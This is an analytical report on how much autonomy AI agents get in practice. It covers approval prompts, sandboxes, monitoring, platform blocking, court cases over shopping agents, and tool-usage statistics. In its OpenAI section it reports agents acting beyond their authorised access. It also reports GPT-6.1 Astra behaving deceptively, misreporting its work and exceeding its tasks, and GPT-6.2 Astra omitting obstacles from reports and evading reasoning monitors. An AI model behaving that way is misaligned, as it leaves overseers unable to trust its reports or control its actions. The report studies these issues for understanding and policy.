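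The research agents had something close to an automatic check, AI reviewers that rejected every draft, but it helped them little. The kind of feedback seems to matter. A Rust compiler's error message usually gives the line at fault, whereas a monthly loss doesn't identify the discount that caused it. The AI reviewers listed the fatal flaws in the research alongside minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as about equally important.

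An agent may also be unable to see its own mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failed freelance projects to agents that couldn't verify their work, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking at the result or clicking through it. Agents did better at writing reports and making charts with code. A script can't grade a report either, so agents may do better at these tasks simply because models handle text and code better than moving images.

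The port was also easier because nobody had to decide what the program should do. Such decisions are mostly settled in a freelance brief, but nearly all of them are left open in a research question. It is hard to tell how much this mattered apart from ease of checking, since jobs with precise goals also tend to be the ones that software can check.

Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) offers a partial test, because it describes loosely stated projects that mostly produced software. The newsletter's writers had early access to the model and used it for about a month. They report building a dozen tools for their own use and an "incomplete but functional" replacement for GitHub and Vercel, which programmers use to store code and publish websites. They chose what to build and judged the results themselves. If their account is fair, a vague goal is less of an obstacle when a person can try each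 version and ask for changes, which no one did for the agents in the two research papers.

If missing or unhelpful checks cause much of the problem, developers can add better ones. The second version of the shop improved partly because Anthropic made the agent check its figures before quoting a price. For research, Kirgis and colleagues suggest that an AI reviewer that could reliably judge quality might drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. Their reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, which were bad, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have done the same. Testing the same reviewers on strong papers by people would show whether the reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones.

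## How much freedom users and developers give agents

The agents in the two research projects could work for days with little interference. Most people give an agent far less freedom. They start with settings that make it stop often, then loosen some of those settings as they get used to the agent. Sometimes the developer also changes the defaults. An agent that never works for more than a minute at a time may be able to work for an hour.

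### What the settings control

Users and developers limit an agent by choosing which tools it has, which actions need approval, which files and networks it can reach, and when it must stop and ask.

Turning a tool off is the bluntest of these controls. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can write a "deny" rule for a tool. According to Anthropic, the harness enforces the rule in every mode, even the one that skips approval prompts. Writing "don't delete anything" in the prompt influences what the model tries to do, but Anthropic warns that such instructions don't change what Claude Code allows.

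Approval rules let an agent take certain actions only after someone agrees. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code originally asked by default before every file change and shell command. Users who got tired of this could approve some commands in advance, such as the one that runs a project's tests.

OpenAI offers three sandbox settings for Codex. In "read-only", the agent can read files but needs approval to edit them or run a command. In "workspace-write", the usual setting for work on the user's own machine, it can edit files in the project's folder and run routine commands there. OpenAI explains that the network stays off in this setting until the user turns it on, and that the user can then list sites the agent may or may not contact. The third setting, "danger-full-access", removes the limits on both files and networks.

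Sandboxing limits what an agent can reach, while approval lets the user stop an action before it happens. An agent confined to one folder might ruin that folder but nothing else, even if it never asks for approval. If an agent has full access and asks before every command, it can still do anything its user approves by mistake. OpenAI uses both safeguards when its staff run Codex, letting the agent contact expected sites, blocking some others and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones.

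An agent can also stop to ask a question that no rule requires, so part of its freedom depends on the model's own habits.

### Longer turns in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (18 February 2026) looked at how people use these controls. It drew on whole Claude Code sessions and on individual tool calls from Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build agents on Claude.

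The researchers timed each turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

This rise was smooth, without a jump at each new model release. Anthropic takes this as evidence that better models weren't the only cause, and suggests that heavy users were also trusting the tool more and trying bigger jobs. The argument is partly convincing, but users switching to a new model at different times would also smooth out a jump. The longest turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and people may have gone back from holiday projects to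 narrower tasks at work.

Turn length is a rough measure of freedom, because turns can get shorter even while users hand over more work. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, and so does a model that splits the job among several copies of itself.

The settings users chose are more direct evidence. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approve, which removes all approval prompts, in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

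Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and stop it when something looks wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Another problem with reading these figures as growing trust is that the most experienced users are not typical beginners who stayed on. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. Many of these heavy users may have wanted fewer prompts from the start.

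Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of these stops. It lacked credentials or access, or asked for approval before acting, in another 23%. The second group of stops comes from permissions, so a better model would still have to make many of them.

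### Almost a million tool calls

Anthropic could see only individual tool calls from agents that other companies build. It had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 of these calls. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

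The figures for human involvement are probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes identified a person where there wasn't one, so the true share of calls without a human is likely more than 27%. However, a company may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

The 0.8% is the share of calls that were irreversible, so the share of jobs that included an irreversible step could be higher. An agent that makes 120 calls while planning an event and then emails the guests has an irreversible share of about 0.8%, even though the email is the part that matters. In the whole sample, 0.8% comes to about 8,000 calls. Also, nearly half of all the calls were for software work, where people can usually test a result before they release it.

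People were less involved in harder work. They were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, probably because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps one by one.

Claude also scored groups of similar calls for risk and autonomy, from 1 to 10. Agents that sent meeting reminders by themselves averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Agents that fetched patients' medical records on request averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few groups scored high on both. In early 2026, people mostly gave agents freedom where mistakes would do little harm, but Anthropic expects more groups to score high on both as agents spread to other industries.

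### Deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes from the smooth rise in turn length and its own staff's experience that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times staff stepped in per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

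If the overhang exists, agents could become much freer without any new model. People would only have to change their settings.

Anthropic warns against measuring the overhang by comparing the 99.9th percentile turn, about 42 minutes, with METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, about five hours. A turn's length is how long the agent runs, while METR's horizon is based on how long tasks take people. METR also tests models with no user to answer their questions and no real-world consequences.

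How much autonomy a model can handle also depends on how often its user can tolerate failure, since the tasks it can complete are much shorter when it has to succeed more reliably. A user who closely supervises an agent that works with live customer data isn't necessarily wasting its abilities. The overhang, meaning autonomy that models could handle but users don't give them, is most plausible for work that is easy to check and undo, which includes a lot of programming but little banking.

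### How carefully people approve

Approval prompts protect users only if they read them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of these prompts. The company had earlier reported 93%, and Vidmar (2026) points out in *Anthropic Turned Off the Human Reviewer. Its Own Numbers Explain Why* that neither post explains the difference.

Most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. When the same users have something substantial to judge, they do reject it often, turning down 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

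In a controlled study of 1,053 paid testers, human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Auto mode, in which a second AI model checks each action in place of the user, caught 89.0% of the same commands. People's catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved. People blocked only 6 that auto mode had let through, so adding human review to auto mode would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%.

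The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may read more closely when their own files are at risk. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Still, the gap is so wide that people could do several times better on their own machines and remain far behind auto mode. Results from real use also favor auto mode, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users who chose auto mode may have differed from the rest in other ways.

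The automatic check also makes mistakes. Vidmar cites Anthropic's estimates that the check misses 17% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

On 14 August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

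If confirmation steps survived several generations of better models, that would suggest agents' present limits will last. Claude Code no longer uses them by default, but many users had already bypassed them. A quarter of interactive sessions were starting with all prompts skipped, and 43% of active command-line users had approved in advance any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows nearly anything. Auto mode ignores such approvals, so it restricts the agent more than these users had chosen to. It gives the agent more freedom only for people who were still answering the prompts. Anthropic's newer personal agent, Claude Duet, still has confirmation steps.

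### Autonomy as a design decision

Developers decide which settings exist and what the defaults are, though users can override a default. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers should deliberately choose how much autonomy an agent has, rather than treat autonomy as an automatic result of better models.

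"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" describes five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show that the levels don't depend on the agent's ability, the paper uses the same model, tools and task at every level. The task is to research and write a report on the use of generative AI in the United States.

A user acting as an operator plans the work, finds the sources and analyses the data, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises a document when asked. A collaborator edits a plan the agent has drafted and splits the work with it. The user might analyse the data and leave the reading to the agent, then take over the reading if the agent starts inventing references. When the user is a consultant, the agent does all the planning and writing, and asks the user which areas to explore and whether its sources are reliable. The user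 can comment or pause the agent but can't take control. An approver is less involved than a consultant, and an observer mainly watches.

More autonomy isn't always better, even for a capable agent. Feng and colleagues recommend the operator level for high-stakes expert work, where somebody has to be accountable, and for people learning a skill. A weak agent can run unattended if its task is simple enough. The researchers also propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would certify how an agent behaves so that other developers know what to expect.

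The thought experiment supports the view that agents will stay limited, since it means that models can improve without companies loosening those limits. But Anthropic's change of default shows how easily a company can reverse a decision about them.

The developer's design also doesn't fully determine how people use the agent. Anthropic's study concludes that autonomy depends on the model, the user and the product together. A user who answers Claude Code's prompts is nominally an approver, but one who approves 97% of them and misses most of the dangerous ones is closer to an observer. A certificate for Claude Code would have to specify the settings, and it still couldn't show how closely the user read the prompts.

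### The case against fully autonomous agents

Some researchers want developers not to build fully autonomous agents. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), by staff of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, defines full autonomy as the ability to write and run code beyond predefined constraints.

Their argument starts from the fact that the language models inside agents make errors and give inconsistent answers. When a model only chooses a tool, an error means it picks the wrong one. When it controls a series of steps, one error can cause others, and when nothing limits the code it writes, the result may be unrelated to what anyone wanted. Attackers who use prompt injection can exploit the same freedom to steal confidential information, then use that information to harm the user or find new victims. People who have come to trust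 an agent are slower to notice these problems.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that autonomy has benefits, such as agents that can help more because they need less guidance. But they find that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that an agent with complete freedom to write and run code could override human control altogether. They prefer semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

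Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on a review of products and earlier research, and they didn't measure how much harm agents at each level cause. Their definition of a fully autonomous agent is also hard to apply. Their table of agent levels includes any model that "creates & executes new code", which would include Codex and Claude Code. The text adds the condition "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent in a working sandbox. By the table's definition, developers have been selling fully autonomous agents for some time. The text's definition is more useful, because it turns the proposal into a rule that an agent must never be able to remove its own limits.

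Anthropic's approval data cast doubt on the idea that keeping a person involved makes agents safer. People asked to approve every step caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. Mitchell and colleagues could fairly reply that this shows a problem with badly designed approval steps and doesn't justify unrestricted agents. The automatic check that did better is itself a constraint that people imposed. It is still disputed whether one AI model can safely replace a person in monitoring another.

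### Why companies loosen the controls

Customers push developers to make agents interrupt them less. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a company whose engineers hated sitting over approval prompts, but whose security and legal staff considered skipping them too dangerous. One of the engineers, Kai Zhou, had begun building his own automatic approver before Anthropic released one. He now usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in on them.

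An agent that waits for approval also can't work overnight. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents in auto mode while its engineers sleep and has finished code ready for review in the morning. Anthropic says that auto mode users at its business customers submit about 25% more code changes than others. Early adopters may have been more productive to begin with, but sales teams can still cite the figure. Anthropic also stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers for the extra computation that auto mode's automatic check needs.

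Competition also pushes companies to give agents more freedom, since a company whose agent asks for permission more often than a rival's risks losing customers. But security departments refuse products that look reckless, which is partly why Anthropic markets auto mode as a compromise between asking often and skipping every check.

### Pauses and a shelved model at OpenAI

NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that agents repeatedly acted outside their authorised access in 2026, and that by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about such activity by its own agents. OpenAI responded by giving its newest models less freedom.

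OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and had kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI also began to monitor all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, so running a capable agent has become noticeably more expensive.

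OpenAI began a second pause on 20 September and resumed training its frontier models 11 days later, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. When training resumed on 1 October, the most advanced models had no internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI intends to keep them offline until it has adequate safeguards. The company has set no date for restoring access.

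These restrictions applied to models in training and to OpenAI's internal work. The company launched Dots to the public on 29 September, during the second pause, so its customers' agents were gaining freedom while its unreleased models were being restricted.

In late September OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation.

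According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the same model was less prone to "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is complete, and Jain said it was hard to balance persistence against staying within bounds. The calendar agent faces a small version of this problem when the calendar service refuses to move Priya's meeting. Emailing Priya would be useful persistence, but moving the meeting with a colleague's login would be overstepping. Training that rewards a model for getting past obstacles may encourage both.

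Agents may not get more freedom as they become more reliable, because an agent can get better at completing tasks while also giving its developer new reasons to restrict it.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, within two months of shelving its predecessor and days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It isn't clear how far the new model fixes the shelved model's faults. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes passages from OpenAI's safety report that compare it with GPT-6 Astra, the last version the company had released. OpenAI found similar results on most tests of whether the model behaves as intended, but GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.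 Both findings matter for autonomy because a user who no longer approves each step depends on the agent's reports and on automatic monitoring.

OpenAI responded by expanding its monitoring and tightening access to the model's more permissive versions. At launch, it planned to offer the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests only to a small group of separately approved users. Two customers with the same model can therefore have agents with quite different amounts of freedom.

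## Whether websites, banks and courts let agents act

An agent with full permission from its user and its developer still has to work on other people's computers. Shops can block it, banks can decline its payments, and courts can order its developer to stop.

### One purchase from search to delivery

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a coffee grinder, and the agent opens a shop's website in a browser. The shop's terms of use may forbid automated visitors, and its software may detect and block them. The shop may also publish a robots.txt file, which lists the pages each automated visitor should avoid, but visitors can ignore it.

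The agent has to log in to use the customer's saved address and card. The shop might text a code to the customer's phone or show a puzzle designed to stop bots, and the agent may then have to wait for the customer.

At checkout, the bank that issued the card approves or declines the payment. Banks look for unusual behaviour, and an agent's order from a data centre at 3 a.m. can look like fraud. European rules also require two proofs of identity for most online card payments, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and tie each approval to a specific amount and payee. An agent can't provide a fingerprint, but banks can exempt small and low-risk payments from this requirement.

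Two days later the wrong grinder arrives. Nearly every US state has adopted a model law from 1999 under which software can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed it, so the user has probably bought the grinder and must rely on the shop's returns policy. If the user tells the bank they never ordered it, the shop can produce a record of a customer logging in and paying, but not of what the user asked the agent to buy.

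### Amazon's block on Muse

On 20 September 2026, Amazon began blocking Meta's agent, Muse, while it browsed Amazon.com, and showed users a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the store's Conditions of Use. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse and Meta had declined. Amazon complained that Meta never told it Muse would visit, that the agent doesn't identify itself, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, which are kept in secure storage.

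Amazon couldn't use its robots.txt file to stop Meta's Muse. The file bars 99 named agents from the whole site, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026), but Muse sends no name that Amazon could add. Meta had told users that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity". Amazon detected it anyway, so an agent that resembles an ordinary customer can't count on going unnoticed.

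Meta could address some of Amazon's complaints, for instance by labelling Muse's visits. But Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, and a more capable Muse would presumably do so just as much. Amazon has commercial reasons to object, since it sells advertising on those pages and has its own shopping agents, including Buy for Me, which orders goods from other companies' websites.

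### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Amazon had already sued another company, the AI start-up Perplexity, over the same issue in November 2025. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome. It also claimed that within 24 hours of Amazon blocking Comet in August, Perplexity released a version that evaded the block. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed the browser's label to get past Amazon.

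In its lawsuit, Amazon accused Perplexity of breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, Perplexity replied that Amazon only wanted to protect its advertising, because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see it.

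On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that bars the disputed conduct while a case continues, though she had indicated that it was a close call. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on a 2016 case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures gathered people's social media contacts in one place and sent messages through Facebook with its users' consent. The court held it liable because it continued after Facebook told it to stop.

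The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended it within days and threw it out on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026) wrote for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all.

His reasoning depends on how Comet works. The browser runs on the customer's machine and exchanges pages with Amazon. The Assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly.

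Perplexity compared this to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon answered that Safari doesn't decide where to click, and that when the Assistant acts autonomously on instructions from Perplexity's servers, the actions are Perplexity's. Smith sided with Perplexity. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and he treated the Assistant as a tool the customer uses to enter the store. He also said that courts must read an ambiguous criminal law narrowly, and that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary shoppers into criminals if they had helped Perplexity get in.

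The court also found little evidence of harm. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, but customers who pick a poor shopping agent may not blame the shop. According to Perplexity, Amazon's security expert couldn't fully reproduce the risks Amazon described.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Perplexity asked for a dismissal at a hearing on 20 November. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the judge thought at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear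 Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that by 1 December the judge had cut some of the amended lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The case continues without the March injunction.

### Permission from the user but not from the site

The August ruling didn't decide whether the user's permission or the site's counts, because the court concluded that Perplexity probably hadn't entered Amazon's computers. It therefore doesn't establish a right to send an agent anywhere its user can go. The Power Ventures ruling still stands, so a company that does enter a site's computers can break the law by ignoring the site's refusal, even if its users agree.

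Where the browser runs may therefore matter a great deal. Comet runs on the customer's machine, whereas each Dot runs on a cloud computer supplied by OpenAI, which would send the requests to any shop the Dot visits. Smith left open whether a developer could control an agent so closely that the developer itself counts as accessing the site. That argument looks stronger against a cloud agent than it did against Comet, though a court could still decide that the customer is the one using the cloud computer.

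Giving agents open-ended goals would also strengthen Amazon's argument that the developer is responsible. The court described a customer who uses the Assistant to carry out specific acts on Amazon.com. If an agent orders a grinder because it saw an email about the old one breaking, it is harder to say that the customer accessed the site.

The ruling does not require Amazon to admit agents. Smith notes that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, which customers accept when they open an account. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* (2026) predicted that websites might turn to such terms and to technical barriers. Amazon used both against Muse less than seven weeks after the ruling. Search Engine Journal points out that Amazon's terms bind the shopper, not Meta. A shopper who keeps sending an unwanted agent could therefore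 breach the contract even when the agent's developer has broken no hacking law.

### Signed orders and signed visits

Several companies have designed ways for agents to shop openly, most of which rely on digital signatures. The signer uses a secret key to produce a code for a particular message, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the message and whether it has changed.

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. If the user is present, the shop signs a record of the basket and its price, and the user approves it by signing on a phone or another device. If the agent will shop alone, the user signs instructions in advance, such as "a burr grinder, under $80, before Friday". The bank receives a separate record showing that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. In a dispute, the shop can produce the signed instructions. They would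 settle an argument about a $200 grinder, but not one about a $75 grinder that is too big for the user's shelf, because they didn't specify a size.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe released the same month, needs no signature from the user. The agent sends the order to the shop's server, which replies with the full price including tax and delivery. When the user confirms, the payment company issues a token that works only at that shop, up to a set amount and for a limited time. The shop charges the token and handles delivery and returns as usual. It can check that the order came from OpenAI and that the token is valid, but it has to trust OpenAI's claim that the user confirmed.

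Neither protocol identifies an agent that is only browsing. Some developers identify these agents by signing each request they send to a website, using a method called Web Bot Auth. The developer publishes a public key, which the website uses to check the signature. Ordinary software labels are much weaker evidence, since any program can use Chrome's label.

| Scheme | Who signs or issues what | What the shop can verify | What it still can't tell |
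|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Payments Protocol | The shop signs the basket, and the user signs the basket or advance instructions | The user approved this basket or these limits | Whether the instructions captured what the user wanted |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The payment company issues a restricted token | The order came from the agent's developer, and the token covers it | Whether the user really confirmed |
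| Web Bot Auth | The agent's developer signs each request | Which developer runs the agent | Who the user is and what they allowed |

A shop that can identify an agent can refuse it more easily. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity was largely about this. Amazon wanted Comet to identify its agent whenever it was active, which would have let Amazon block it. Signatures can reassure a shop that worries about fraud, but they give a developer little reason to identify its agent to a shop that doesn't want agents.

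Shops and shoppers may prefer the ordinary website even when a purpose-built connection exists. In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which used its protocol to sell goods inside ChatGPT. About six months later, it scaled the feature back and let shops send buyers to their own checkouts. Walmart had found that shoppers were about a third as likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT as when they clicked through to its website. This is weak evidence about what agents can do, since the user still had to choose and confirm each purchase.

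### Decisions that the law reserves for people

Legislators have barred agents from making some decisions alone, however well the agents perform. In 2026 California banned firing decisions made by AI alone. An employer's agent could presumably still collect attendance records, compare them with company policy and draft a dismissal letter, but a person would have to make the decision.

EU data-protection law covers more kinds of decision. Companies may not let software alone make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as refusing a loan. The exceptions are when the person explicitly consents, a contract makes the automated decision necessary, or a specific law allows it. Even with consent or a contract, the person can demand that a human review the case.

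Such laws work only as well as the human review they require. Users of Claude Code approve nearly all of the agent's requests, and a manager who approved an agent's recommended dismissals as readily would hardly be reviewing them. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score. A company therefore can't always escape the rule by having an employee pass on the software's answer.

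Neither law restricts an agent's tools. An agent with a browser and a payroll system login could carry out a dismissal from start to finish. The employer would be breaking the law by allowing this, but the software might not prevent it.

### Delay or a lasting limit

Blocking pushes agents towards purpose-built connections. A shop that offers an official checkout for agents and blocks all other agent access can decide exactly what an agent may do there. It might let the agent buy a grinder but not read years of past orders. If most large sites did this, an agent with a browser would in practice be limited to approved connections, even though it could in theory use any site.

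That outcome requires sites to act alike, and so far they haven't. Shopify welcomed Muse while Amazon shut it out, and an agent that can't buy a grinder on Amazon can try another shop. Small shops have more to gain from an extra customer than from showing people advertisements. The August ruling also took away, at least for now, Amazon's best legal means of stopping agents that run on the customer's own machine.

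The reason for a barrier predicts how long it will last better than its current strength does. Banks and shops that fear fraud should relax as signed instructions make disputes easier to settle. A company that earns money from human attention has no such reason to relax, and legislators who want a person held responsible when a worker is fired won't be satisfied by a more accurate agent. Agents therefore seem likely to gain fairly broad access to ordinary shopping, though late, and to remain restricted on dominant platforms and in decisions about people's jobs or credit.

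Even a dominant platform may let a blocked agent return if it is paid enough. Amazon and Meta are already business partners, so Meta could offer Amazon a commission on everything Muse buys there. If Amazon accepted, Muse could shop on the site again, but perhaps only through a connection Amazon designed.

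## What deployed agents are used for and how fast use is spreading

Most evidence from 2025 and early 2026 suggests that people use agents mainly for software work, and less for office tasks and research. Shopping seems to be a small part of use, although shopping agents have led to court cases. Researchers have counted tool downloads, analysed logs of coding sessions, compared product documents and surveyed managers, but no single source covers every use.

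### Counting agent tools

Stein, who works at the UK's AI Security Institute, built the largest of these datasets from public MCP servers. Most came from GitHub and the rest from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. The first search found 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates, then used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to filter out entries that were only documentation or unrelated code. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

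The same model then classified each tool as a perception, reasoning or action tool. Perception tools read data, such as next week's meetings. Reasoning tools analyse or plan without interacting with outside systems. Action tools change something, such as by moving a meeting, editing a file or sending cryptocurrency. The model also matched each tool to a type of work, using the US Department of Labor's list of occupational tasks, and labelled each server as narrow-purpose or general-purpose. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning checked 100 tools each and agreed with 81% of the perception, reasoning and action labels. Six experts agreed with the model only 72% of the time on whether a server was narrow-purpose or general-purpose.

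Stein used downloads as a rough measure of use, since a published tool may have no users. Download counts are available for the 3,854 servers listed in the main public libraries of JavaScript and Python packages.

### More tools that change things

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and nearly all the general-purpose servers that people downloaded could also act, for instance by controlling a browser or running code.

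The general-purpose share of downloads rose because people's choices shifted toward those servers, which stayed at about 21% of all servers published. Downloads of purpose-built servers grew too. Monthly downloads of all servers rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. If the split in January was close to November's, downloads of purpose-built servers grew nearly 150-fold even as their share fell.

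Stein fitted a curve to the general-purpose share that levels off at 55%, but the 95% confidence interval for that ceiling runs from 50% to 100%. The data are therefore compatible with either a lasting split between the two kinds of tool or an almost complete shift to general-purpose ones.

The rise in action tools also needs careful reading, because Stein measures use by downloads and counts each download as one use of every tool on the server. If someone installs a calendar server with one tool for listing events and two for changing them, but only uses it to check next week's events, Stein would count one use of a perception tool and two uses of action tools. A browser server with separate tools for clicking, typing and scrolling also counts for more than one that combines them. This counting method probably doesn't explain a rise of 38 percentage points, but it does mean that the 65%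 isn't the share of agents' steps that change something. Many of the changes are also minor, since editing a file counts as an action. Fewer than 1% of the API tool calls that Anthropic sampled looked irreversible.

Software and other IT work made up 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service came next, with 18% of tools and 5% of downloads. Outside finance, few tools served occupations where a bad decision does serious harm, and those that did usually covered a less risky part of the job. For example, medical tools processed images but didn't authorise prescriptions.

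The number of servers that can make payments rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The number of public tools of all kinds grew about as fast, rising 36-fold over the same months.

AI coding agents helped write 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. Stein detected this from traces such as a saved code change that names an AI co-author. This method misses AI-assisted servers that carry no such trace, so the true share is probably higher. Part of the rise, however, could come from coding agents labelling their work more consistently.

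Public download counts leave out private tools, such as a bank's internal agent or a calendar connector that a Claude subscriber switches on in the app. The downloads they do include typically come from a developer adding a server to a coding agent on a new virtual machine, and Stein cautions that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. Smithery's usage counts, which include servers that run remotely, put IT's share at 80% instead of 90%. About half of the downloads with a known location came from the United States, but a machine in an American data centre counts as American wherever its user lives.

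### Ten steps before a person steps in

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025) studied private systems by interviewing 20 teams and surveying 306 practitioners who build them. Their main results cover the 86 surveyed systems that were already in use or in a pilot.

The mix of work is quite different from the mix in the downloads. Technology was the most common field, at 48% of the systems, followed by finance and banking at 44% and corporate services at 42%. Respondents could choose several fields, so an agent that writes software for a bank might count twice. But agents at insurers and banks rely on internal tools that a count of public servers can't include, which probably explains much of the difference.

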